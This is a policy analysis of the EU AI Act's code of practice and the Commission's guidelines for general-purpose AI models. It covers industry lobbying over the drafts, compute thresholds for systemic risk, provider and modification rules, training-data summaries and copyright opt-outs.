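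After the third draft, Microsoft asked the drafters to make assessing harmful manipulation optional as well. It argued that manipulation depends mostly on how a company builds a model into a product, and that Article 5 of the Act already bans manipulative AI systems. The drafters kept harmful manipulation among the risks that signatories must assess.

The final text also gives fundamental rights more weight than the third draft did. Signatories must consider risks to those rights when they look for other systemic risks, although discrimination did not return to the list of risks they must always assess.

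### Outside evaluators

Campaigners wanted mandatory external evaluation because a company that tests its own model has an interest in a favourable result. Developers generally preferred to assess themselves, as *The AI Act's GPAI Code* notes.

Under the second draft, external evaluators could request enough time, engineering support and computing power for their tests, along with "non-restrictive" access to the model. Microsoft replied that this went far beyond current practice, in which developers give selected assessors access under strict security and confidentiality conditions. Google warned that mandatory outside assessments could expose intellectual property and create bottlenecks.

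The third draft still provided for external assessment before and after a model's release. Microsoft cited recital 114 of the Act, which allows internal or external testing "as appropriate", and said that few outside experts could assess systemic risks at the model level. It proposed that the Code merely encourage external assessment before release, and only when three conditions all held: the model posed additional risks compared with existing ones, the company lacked the expertise to assess them, and it could find qualified assessors.

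The second condition would have exempted almost any frontier developer with a strong safety team. It would also have removed the independence campaigners wanted, since a company's expertise does not make it a neutral judge of its own model. Küsters, by contrast, complained in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP* that the draft left the role of external evaluation unclear.

The drafters kept external evaluation mandatory. Under the final Code, a signatory must bring in qualified independent evaluators unless its model is similarly safe to one that has already gone through the process, or it has searched for evaluators and found none. Microsoft did not get the optional rule it wanted, though the second exception addresses the shortage of assessors it described.

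### Copyright

The employers' federation BusinessEurope called copyright the "make or break" chapter of the Code in a paper. A source at an AI governance non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry resisted the copyright measures far more strongly than it resisted external evaluation.

The second draft required "copyright due diligence" on datasets developers obtained from others. Microsoft asked the drafters to delete Measures 2.3 and 2.4, arguing that they would reverse the burden of proof by making companies prove their compliance. Google would accept due diligence if the Code required only "reasonable efforts".

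In the third draft, the chairs replaced due diligence with "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about such datasets. They also replaced a ban on uses of the model that infringe copyright with reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output. The wording matches Google's request, but "reasonable efforts" is a standard legal phrase, so the chairs could have chosen it without Google's suggestion.

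Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council objected that the burden of proof fell on authors, saying of the developers that "they never asked, and now we have to prove they used it". Writers often cannot tell whether a company trained a model on their books, because the company holds the records. *Intellectual property for all*, by the German authors' rights group Initiative Urheberrecht, had already described the process as "participation without influence" after the second draft.

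Some civil society groups wanted stronger copyright rules, but COMMUNIA (2025), which defends the public domain and users' rights, found some of the second draft's measures "unduly broad".

The final Code contains no separate measure on checking third-party datasets, but it requires technical safeguards against infringing output, whereas the third draft required only reasonable efforts.

### The charge of privileged access

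Corporate Europe Observatory bases its criticism mainly on how little other participants could do in meetings. They had to submit questions beforehand through Slido, a polling tool, and the AI Office normally took up only the ten with the most votes. Ordinary participants could not unmute themselves or write comments during meetings, though some had speaking slots. Participants sometimes had to request a slot before seeing the document under discussion.

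Civil society groups had long asked for their own workshop but got one only after the third draft. According to Van der Geest, the organisers then told them that only minor changes were possible. Small organisations often had only one or two people to follow the whole process. In *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025), the European Writers' Council called the procedures flawed and favourable to the AI industry.

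Campaigners also questioned the independence of the consultants supporting the AI Office. Wavestone, the lead contractor, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Accenture, a consultancy that partners with several model providers, had bought the second contractor, Intellera. The third, the think tank CEPS, had Google, Meta and Microsoft as paying corporate members. Insiders said the contractors prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters.

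Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said such ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest but may still be politically problematic. In June 2025, Euronews (2025) reported that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Later that month, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access as drafting came to an end.

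One argument for the workshops is that developers have to carry out the measures and know better than most outsiders whether they are feasible. An evaluation requirement that no company can meet would not protect anyone. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain said the arrangement "could be seen as a compromise", because the AI Office had also included civil society, which the Act did not require.

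This justifies inviting developers to separate workshops, but it does not explain why the other participants lacked the promised minutes. They could have used the minutes to challenge developers' claims about cost and feasibility. Authors also have practical knowledge, for example about whether developers respect their opt-outs from AI training, but they had no comparable series of meetings with the chairs.

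There is strong evidence that developers had better access, but it is harder to measure what they gained from it. The drafters accepted some of their requests and rejected others, and could have made some of the changes developers asked for because of legal reasons.

### Reactions to the result

Reporters Without Borders left the process before it ended, while other campaigners stayed because they feared that the Code would become weaker without them. One representative who stayed worried that the AI Office would use their participation to "rubber stamp" the outcome.

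Industry groups were not satisfied either. Twelve European digital associations called the third draft an "encouraging - but still insufficient" step, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. CCIA Europe, whose members include Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple, said the final Code still imposed a disproportionate burden, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. Bitkom (2025), the German digital association, found the final Code simpler than the early drafts and closer to the Act, but criticised its testing duties as extensive and vague.

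BSA (2025), a software industry group whose members include Microsoft, welcomed the added flexibility and stronger protection for trade secrets. Google said the final Code came closer to Europe's economic goals "than where it began", but remained concerned that the Act and the Code would slow down AI in Europe, according to Brussels Signal's *Unlike Meta, Google signs EU AI Code of Practice* (2025).

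## Which models and companies are covered

The Code describes how a provider can meet its duties, but a company first has to find out whether it has any. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code, address that question. They do not bind companies, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A company can work through them as a series of tests.

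### General-purpose models and the 10^23 threshold

The Act defines a GPAI model by its "significant generality". Because this is hard to measure, the Commission uses two criteria that companies can check. It normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can either generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video.

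The figure is based on recital 98, which describes models as general if they have at least a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and were trained on a large amount of data. The Commission estimated that training eight models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters took from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 operations. It singled out language because a model that generates language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. Image and video generators have a narrower range of abilities but can still serve many purposes.

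A model can meet both conditions and still fall outside the rules if it performs only a narrow set of tasks well. One example in the guidelines is a model trained with 10^24 operations that only transcribes speech. A chess program or a weather model is also narrow, and it fails the condition on outputs too. A model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations can exceptionally be covered if it performs a wide range of tasks competently.

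The threshold covers many models that are far from the frontier. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites the research group Epoch AI, which counted at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 that may be.

### Counting the computation

For dense language models, in which every parameter helps to process every piece of text, a company can use a rule of thumb:

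computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For this formula, the guidelines cite a 2020 paper on scaling laws. Its first author, Jared Kaplan, is now chief science officer at Anthropic.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations. This is above the first threshold and below 10^25, so the model is a GPAI model that the Act does not presume to carry systemic risk. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on the same amount of text takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, so the Act presumes that it carries systemic risk. With 15 trillion training tokens, a model reaches 10^25 at about 111 billion parameters.

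A company can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. In one of the Commission's examples, Nvidia H100 chips run at half their peak of 989 trillion operations per second. At that speed, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 operations in a little over three weeks.

The computation counted toward the 10^25 threshold includes the main training run, fine-tuning and, as a general rule, everything else that contributes to the model's capabilities. A provider that generates 100 private synthetic samples and trains on the best ten must count the computation used to generate all 100. It can leave out safety evaluations, failed experiments and the training of separate reward models, which score a model's answers during training.

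A provider can also leave the training of a parent model out of the compute count when it uses distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one. Suppose a developer spends 10^26 operations on a large model and distils it into a small one for less than 10^25. By the count alone, the presumption does not apply to the small model, even if it keeps much of the large model's ability. The Commission could argue that both belong to one model's life cycle, since it treats whatever a provider develops from a large training run as the same model. The guidelines do not specify which rule prevails.

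Estimates may be off by up to 30 percent. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith could therefore have used slightly more than 10^25.

### Systemic risk by presumption or designation

A model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is only presumed to have high-impact capabilities, because the legal test is how it compares with the most advanced models. The European Commission can designate a model below that figure as having systemic risk only if it finds, using the criteria in Annex XIII to the Act, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The provider's extra duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons, and it can ask again six months after a refusal.

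If a provider passes the threshold and does not notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model. The duties apply from the moment the model met the legal condition, and the provider may face a fine.

### Providers and the EU market

The guidelines apply the Act's definition of a provider to less obvious cases. A developer that uploads a model to someone else's online repository remains the provider. When a consortium commissions a model, the consortium's coordinator is usually the provider.

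A model can reach the EU market through a download, a cloud service, a chatbot or an API, which lets other software use the model. The Commission also counts some internal uses, such as running a process that is essential to a service for customers.

A developer outside the EU can count as a model's provider even if it never deals with anyone in the EU. Suppose a US developer supplies a model to a Canadian software firm, which builds it into a product and sells that product in France. The Commission treats the US developer as the provider unless it has clearly excluded distribution and use of the model in the EU. If it has, and the Canadian firm sells there anyway, the Canadian firm becomes the provider and would have to document a model that it did not train and may know little about.

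### The open-source exemption

The exemption for open models lifts the two documentation duties and also frees a provider based outside the EU from appointing a representative there. It does not cover models with systemic risk, so the 70-billion-parameter model in the example could qualify, but the 400-billion-parameter one could do so only if its provider rebutted the presumption.

A developer that publishes a model's weights qualifies for the AI Act's open-source exemption only if the licence also lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence does not qualify if it limits use to research or non-commercial purposes, or if it requires large companies to get separate permission. Meta's Llama 3 licence required this of companies with more than 700 million monthly users. A developer may still forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental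 rights, provided the restriction is proportionate and does not single out particular groups of users.

The provider also must not make money from access to the model. The European Commission includes indirect income, such as from compulsory support contracts or from hosting the model only on a website with paid advertisements. Collecting users' personal data in return for access normally counts too, unless the provider uses the data only to keep the model secure. The provider may still sell optional services, such as a premium version alongside the free model.

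The usage information that the provider publishes must cover the model's capabilities, its limitations, and the technical means others need to build it into their own systems.

### Notification and rebuttal

Developers reserve computing power before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total computation before the run starts. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of making it, which may be months before the model is finished. A provider with a lower estimate must keep monitoring its use of computation, because later training can bring the total above the threshold.

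In the notification, providers state the amount of computation to two significant figures and explain how they estimated it. They file the notification through EU SEND, a secure platform described on the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page.

With the notification, the provider can argue that its model should not be classified as having systemic risk. The most promising argument is usually that the model is not among the most advanced. The provider has to supply evidence, such as benchmark scores or, if training is unfinished, forecasts of them. The European Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the architecture, the training data and the tools the model will use. The Commission then considers, among other things, how far the model exceeds the threshold, so the argument is more likely to succeed for a model at 1.1 × 10^25 than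 for one at 10^26.

The Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason for exemption. A highly capable model trained to refuse requests about weapons still carries the risk, although the refusals can help the developer meet its duty to reduce it.

The extra duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse its decision. Before rejecting an argument, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its reply.

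Because the standard moves with the frontier, the outcome can depend on timing. A model that would be among the most advanced in 2026 may be ordinary by 2028, so a provider could win an argument in 2028 that another provider lost in 2026 with an equally capable model.

### Companies that modify someone else's model

Many companies adapt existing models instead of training their own. The European Commission treats such a company as a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's working test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

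Suppose a company adapts the 400-billion-parameter model to legal work by training all its parameters on 10 billion tokens of court decisions. By the rule of thumb, this takes 2.4 × 10^22 operations, less than 0.1% of the original 3.6 × 10^25. To pass the one-third threshold of 1.2 × 10^25, the company would have to train the model on more than 5 trillion tokens. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently come close, and describes the threshold as mainly forward-looking.

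A company that passes the one-third threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model carried systemic risk, however, the Commission presumes the modified one does too. The company must then notify the Commission and meet the duties in Article 55. The Commission argues that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk.

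The limit is lower for companies that cannot find out or estimate how much computation was used to train the original model. It is a third of 10^25 if the original model carries systemic risk and a third of 10^23 if it does not. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the limit falls from 2.1 × 10^24 to about 3.3 × 10^22, so a company can become a provider with about one sixtieth of the computation. Companies that modify models therefore have good reason to ask for the original figure, or to estimate it from published numbers of parameters and tokens.

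The rule also leaves a small gap just below 10^25 operations. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another company adds 1.5 × 10^24, the total passes 10^25. The second company has added only a sixth of the original computation, so it does not become a provider under the one-third test, and the original developer never had to assess systemic risk. The same can happen with any original model above 7.5 × 10^24. The Commission could still argue that the modification significantly changed the model's systemic risk, since the one-third figure is only indicative.

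### One model from the first training run onwards

When a company trains and improves its own model, the European Commission counts all the versions it develops from one large pre-training run as a single model. The model's life cycle begins at the start of that run, not with any smaller experimental runs before it.

The provider can therefore use one set of documentation for a family of versions, as long as it keeps the documents up to date. A single risk assessment is not enough, because the Commission expects assessment and mitigation to continue throughout the model's life cycle, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions. For a model with systemic risk, this work starts during training.

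Computation also adds up across versions. If the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model later spent another 3.8 × 10^24 operations on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards, the total would reach 1.01 × 10^25. The developer would then have to notify the Commission, even if the model had already been on sale for a year.

Under this reading, an outsider that improves a model using half the original amount of computation becomes the provider of a modified model, while an original developer that does the same has only updated its own model.

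### What changed after the consultation

The AI Office set out its first ideas in April 2025 in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*. That approach would have covered more companies than the final text does.

| Question | April 2025 consultation | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| How much computation suggests a GPAI model? | More than 10^22 | More than 10^23 |
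| Which outputs count? | Text or images | Language, text-to-image or text-to-video |
| Can a provider's own changes create a new model? | Yes, above about 3 × 10^21, or 3 × 10^24 for systemic-risk duties | No, if they build on the same large training run |
| When does an outside modifier become a provider? | Above the same fixed amounts | Above a third of the original model's computation |
| What if a modifier takes a model past 10^25? | It takes on the systemic-risk duties if it can be expected to know the original figure | No specific rule |
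| Does paid support end the open-source exemption? | Yes, except between very small companies | Only if users have to buy it |

The change to the modification rule was especially large. Under the final rule, a company can train a 70-billion-parameter model on up to 5 trillion tokens without becoming the provider of the modified model, compared with about 8 billion under the consultation's approach.

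The Commission explains the higher GPAI threshold in a footnote. Several of its original reference models had used less than 10^23 FLOP, but universities and research non-profits had trained them purely for research, so the Commission decided they did not represent the models the Act should cover.

Some changes instead made it harder for providers to argue that their models are not general-purpose. The AI Office had suggested that the provider of a model trained only on code could argue that coding was too narrow a task. The final text drops that example and states that text includes code.

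The final definition of monetisation is more lenient on paid support, as the table shows, although *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Bird & Bird, calls the definition much stricter. The firm also calls it "very welcome" for industry that the later deadline for older models now covers their whole life cycle.

The consultation ran for a month, until 22 May 2025. The Commission also heard from member states through the AI Board and from a pool of experts assembled by its Joint Research Centre. It does not attribute any change in the guidelines to a particular developer or other respondent. The changes to the modification rules favoured both large developers, which can update a model without it counting as a new one, and the many smaller companies that fine-tune models.

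### ESM3 and the limits of the language test

Some models may pose serious risks without handling human language. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model predicts the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters.

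Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of these steps easier, including design and weaponisation. They acknowledge that their assessment is subjective and has no experimental support, and that obtaining materials and working in a laboratory remain serious obstacles. Researchers disagree about how much such tools add to the danger in practice.

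The legal argument depends more on whether ESM3 is a GPAI model than on how dangerous it is, because the Commission can designate only GPAI models as having systemic risk. ESM3 does not generate human language, and the guidelines place specialised models of "physical systems" outside the rules. ESM3 therefore appears to fall outside Article 55, however capable it is at biology.

The computation figure in the paper is probably wrong. Qureshi and colleagues report that training the smallest version took 1.07 × 10^24 operations, ten times the GPAI threshold. But the rule of thumb gives about 6.5 × 10^21 for the 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens they list, which is well below the threshold. The larger figure probably belongs to the family's 98-billion-parameter version. If so, the version that is easiest to misuse fails both the computation test and the language test, and the gap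 is wider than they describe.

Whether the Act could cover ESM3 depends on what generality means. The model performs many tasks, but all concern proteins, and the Act does not specify whether breadth within one science is enough. Annex XIII lists biological sequences as a type of input or output to consider when designating a model, which Qureshi and colleagues take as a sign that legislators had biological risks in mind. Their inclusion does not prove that legislators wanted to cover specialist models, because a general chatbot can also process biological sequences.

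Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission read "generality" more broadly and designate ESM3, preferably while revising the guidelines. Parliament and the Council could also amend the Act to let the Commission designate models that are not general-purpose. Another option is to add biological models to the EU's export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, although these controls would not address misuse within the EU. Revising the guidelines would be the fastest option, but a designation that stretched the definition could be challenged in court.

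### Whether 10^25 still marks the frontier

For language models, the main doubt is whether computation still indicates capability. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote in December 2026 that people often overestimate the computation behind the company's models. Most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes Anthropic as saying that many used "considerably less", and notes a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

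Anthropic's statement suggests that a model can reach the frontier with less computation than outsiders assume. It does not show that any leading Claude model falls below the EU threshold, since 10^26 is ten times that threshold. Better training methods could lower the requirement further. If a certain level of ability takes 8 × 10^25 operations today and the requirement halves every year, a developer could reach that level with 10^25 operations after three years, and the presumption would no longer apply.

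The Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced models, and by then the model might not be one of them, so in one sense the Act would be working as designed. But some dangers depend on what a model can do, regardless of how it compares with others. A model that can help someone build a weapon is still dangerous after other companies release stronger ones. Designation is the main legal remedy for a dangerous model below the threshold, but the Commission has to identify the model first.

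The threshold may also be too low. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Each provider would have to notify the Commission, and those with models well behind the frontier would have to carry out the extra duties or argue that the duties should not apply to them. Raising the threshold would relieve these providers but also make it easier for efficiently trained models to avoid the presumption.

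The Commission calls training computation an imperfect proxy but defends it mainly on practical grounds. Computation combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one number, which companies can estimate fairly easily before training begins, when they have no test results. In the consultation, the AI Office described benchmarks as still too immature to classify models reliably, but the final guidelines leave open using them later to decide whether a model is general-purpose.

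Other simple measures have problems too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed voluntary limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, where models learn much of their skill at science and coding. The EU's count at least includes the computation used for reinforcement learning.

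The Act requires the Commission to change the threshold by delegated act when necessary. In an internal note from early 2026, summarised in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year. It gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, which might have helped with models such as ESM3. By April, experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so, according to Bertuzzi. The text of Article 51 in the online collection *AI Act Documents* gives the threshold as 10^25.

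## What providers must document, publish and do about copyright

The Code's Transparency chapter covers the two documentation duties in Article 53, and its Copyright chapter covers the copyright policy. The public summary of training content has its own mandatory template, so Meta must publish a summary too, as must xAI, which signed only the safety chapter.

### The Model Documentation Form

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) combines both documentation duties in one form. Signatories may use another format, but they must have recorded all the information by the time they place the model on the market. The form covers distribution and licences, the model's design and size, its intended uses, the training process, the data, computing power and energy use. Many answers are short, with a recommended length of 20 words for the architecture and 400 for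 the training process.

Each field shows whether the answer is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream companies. Signatories give downstream companies the information meant for them without waiting for a request. The AI Office must request its information, state the legal basis and purpose, and ask only for what it strictly needs at the time. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office, mainly when they are checking a high-risk system that one company built on another's model.

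The recipients also get different levels of precision. Take the model from the earlier example, with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 4.0 × 10^11 | 100 to 500 billion | 100 to 500 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.5 × 10^13 | About 2 × 10^13 | Nothing |
| Training computation | 3.6 × 10^25 operations | About 10^25 operations | Nothing |
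| Energy used in training | Megawatt-hours | Megawatt-hours | Nothing |
| How the provider obtained the data | Description | Description | Only broad categories, such as web crawling |
| How the provider cleaned the data | Description | Description | Description |

During the drafting, Google asked to report a model's size as a range. The final form lets providers give a range to everyone except the AI Office.

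The form is little help to a company that needs to know whether modifying the model will take it past the one-third threshold. It doesn't give the company the computation or the number of tokens, and the parameter range is too wide for a good estimate. The company can ask for more, and signatories commit to supplying further information that downstream companies need to meet their own duties under the Act, normally within 14 days. But signatories may protect trade secrets, so the company may have to use the lower fixed limit.

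Signatories keep the documentation up to date and retain old versions until ten years after the model went on the market. They must publish contact details for requests, but the Code only encourages them to publish any of the documentation. The training summary is therefore the only one of these documents that most outsiders have a right to read.

### The template for training summaries

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) appeared on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began to apply. In the first of its three sections, the provider identifies itself and the model, describes the types of content and languages in the training data, and gives the amount of data in broad bands. For text, the top band starts at 10 trillion tokens. Maynard points out in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*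 that the bands often group very different models together.

The second section covers the sources of the data, in varying detail:

| Source | What the provider discloses |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names and links for large datasets, a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has such licences, and for which types of content |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
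| Websites that the provider crawled | Crawler names, behaviour and dates, a description of the content, and a list of the main domains |
| User data | Whether it used any, and from which services |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it |
| Anything else | A description |

A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3 percent of all the public data the provider used of one type, such as text or images. For crawled websites, the provider lists the top 10 percent of domains by the amount of content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

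The third section concerns how the provider dealt with copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material.

The Commission protects trade secrets mainly by requiring different amounts of detail for different sources of training data. Providers must disclose the most about public datasets, since their contents are not secret, and the least about licensed data, since the rightsholders already know what they licensed. Providers do not have to disclose the proportions in which they mixed their sources or name individual works. The Commission reasons that Article 53 requires only a summary, which recital 107 describes as "generally comprehensive" rather than technically detailed. The AI Office can check whether a provider has completed the template correctly, but it will not investigate whether a particular book is in the training data.

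A provider must publish the summary by the day the model goes on the market, on its own website and wherever it distributes the model publicly. If it trains the model on further data, it updates the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. For models released before August 2025, the provider may leave gaps if it explains why it cannot reasonably recover the information.

### The five copyright measures

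Developers copy works when they collect and process training data. In the EU, copying normally requires permission, but Article 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive makes an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. It allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for mining unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved that use. For online material, the rightsholder can do this with a machine-readable signal. Signatories of the Copyright chapter commit to five measures to show that they have the copyright policy the Act requires.

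Signatories set out their copyright policy in a single document and make named parts of the organisation responsible for it. The Code encourages them to publish a summary.

**Lawful access.** Their crawlers must not get around paywalls or other technical barriers. They must also avoid websites that courts or public authorities in the European Economic Area have recognised as persistently infringing copyright on a commercial scale.

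**Opt-outs.** Crawlers must obey robots.txt, a file website owners use to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. Signatories must also publish information about their crawlers and how they handle opt-outs, and offer rightsholders automatic notice of changes. Search engine companies such as Google are encouraged to ensure that sites opting out of AI training do not directly lose visibility in search results.

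**Infringing output.** Signatories take proportionate technical steps to stop the model from reproducing protected training content unlawfully. They also forbid infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, warn users about them in the documentation.

**Complaints.** Signatories must give rightsholders a contact point and a way to complain electronically. They must deal with complaints within a "reasonable time", with no fixed deadline, but can ignore those that are manifestly unfounded.

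The opt-out measure depends heavily on robots.txt, which only a site's owner can edit. A novelist whose chapter appears on a magazine's website cannot use the file to opt out. A signal in the work's metadata could travel with it from site to site. But signatories have to follow such a signal only if a standards body has adopted the method, or if the method is technically mature, widely used by rightsholders and generally agreed in EU-level talks. SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025) reports that the Commission began consulting in December 2025 on which methods should qualify.

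Even industry's supporters disagree about how urgent this is. In *The Battle for Data*, a Meta-funded policy brief, Biga (2026) wants clear criteria and standardised, machine-readable opt-outs, because an opt-out system works only if both sides know when a reservation is valid. In *Copyright & AI*, on a technology industry association's blog, Wham (2026) prefers international standards and warns that the Commission could mandate ineffective mechanisms that make AI development more expensive.

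The Code leaves a larger gap for data that others have crawled independently, because its measures on access and opt-outs apply only to crawlers that signatories run or have run for them. Open Future's *Is Web Scraping the Only Copyright Concern for AI?* (2025) criticised the third draft for this focus on crawling, and the final text keeps it. Anthropic says its crawler, ClaudeBot, respects robots.txt, but the company also trains on datasets that it buys or that others have made openly available. Copyright law still applies to those datasets, and the Code states that following the chapter does not amount to complying with that law.

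### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic disclosed

For months, the largest developers published no summaries using the template. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) noted in December that OpenAI and Google had only briefly described their data in the documents accompanying GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Most of the largest developers' summaries came shortly before the AI Office gained the power to impose fines. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before that power began.

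OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) was on time, dated a day before the model's release on 3 September. It follows the template's structure closely and gives some specific answers. OpenAI names its crawler, GPTBot, and lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the models that generated synthetic data. It also discloses that it may train on people's use of ChatGPT and Codex, depending on their settings.

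Other answers fall short of what the template requires. OpenAI gives only categories, such as patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals", where it should list the top domains. It ticks neither yes nor no when asked whether it has licences from rightsholders, but adds a box marked "Other" and describes broad partnerships that may include access to archives.

OpenAI names only one public dataset, Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and lists it only as a source of text. Yet it also ticks images, audio and video for public datasets. If no image dataset exceeded 3 percent of the total, OpenAI must have used at least 34 of them, and the same goes for audio and video. It may have done so, or the list may be incomplete.

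OpenAI reports that it collected its crawled data starting around March 2013, more than two years before the company was founded. Either someone else gathered the earliest material, or the date refers to something other than crawling.

On piracy, OpenAI excludes some websites using a US government list of notorious markets as "a signal". The Code instead refers to sites that European courts and authorities have identified, and OpenAI does not mention those sites in the summary.

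Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family in one document. The first version is dated 2 July 2026, more than seven months after Gemini 3 came out. The template allows a shared summary if the content is identical for all the models. Otherwise, the later models need summaries of their additional data. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) criticises Google for using one document for models with significant differences in training.

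Anthropic publishes separate summaries, such as its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, so readers can compare models. A research group at Trinity College Dublin still objected to the summary's vague wording. Anthropic wrote that "some data" was collected up to a certain date, which leaves open whether other data is newer. OpenAI uses much the same phrase for GPT-6 Astra.

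The lab found that none of the companies had listed the specific websites they crawled. Mistral had not named its crawler either, so a site owner who wanted to block it could not learn from the summary which name to put in robots.txt.

### How complete the summaries are

The lab's assessments use a method from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). The method breaks the template down into 242 checks, such as whether the provider gives its contact details. It scores each check as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, and gives more weight to the more important ones. The scores produce one grade for transparency, meaning how clear, complete and accurate the information is, and another for usefulness, meaning how easily people can find and act on it.

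In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for training summaries from six leading developers and found none. They could assess only five documents, four of them from smaller organisations. The best, for the Swiss AI Initiative's open model Apertus, got an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. The worst, a file for Microsoft's Phi-4 that Microsoft had not explicitly labelled as a training summary, got a D and an F.

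By December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, the project's running tally, had 80 summaries and grades for 64 of them:

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral) | C | C |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
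| Muse Spark (Meta) | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | D+ | D+ |

Meta and xAI score about as well as the companies that signed the Copyright and Transparency chapters. In August the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax, but ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent have since published summaries too.

A provider with a low grade has not necessarily breached the Act, because the researchers counted optional fields as mandatory to reward companies that disclose more. They also had not yet tested their scoring with rightsholders or the AI Office. But the high grades for Apertus and several other models show that a provider can complete the template well. This may be easier for small developers, who often rely on public datasets and have fewer commercial secrets.

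The lab also lists 46 models that seem to lack a required summary, but calls this analysis preliminary. Some may not need one yet. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, came out just after the duty began, and Anthropic would have until August 2027 to publish one if it built the model from the same pre-training run as an earlier model.

### Whether more detail is justified

Rightsholders want to know whether a developer used their work, but they can rarely find out from the summaries. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but the lab found no information about scraped domains in Anthropic's summary. The lab also complains that companies name the Common Crawl archive without saying which dated version they used, so nobody can look up which pages it contained.

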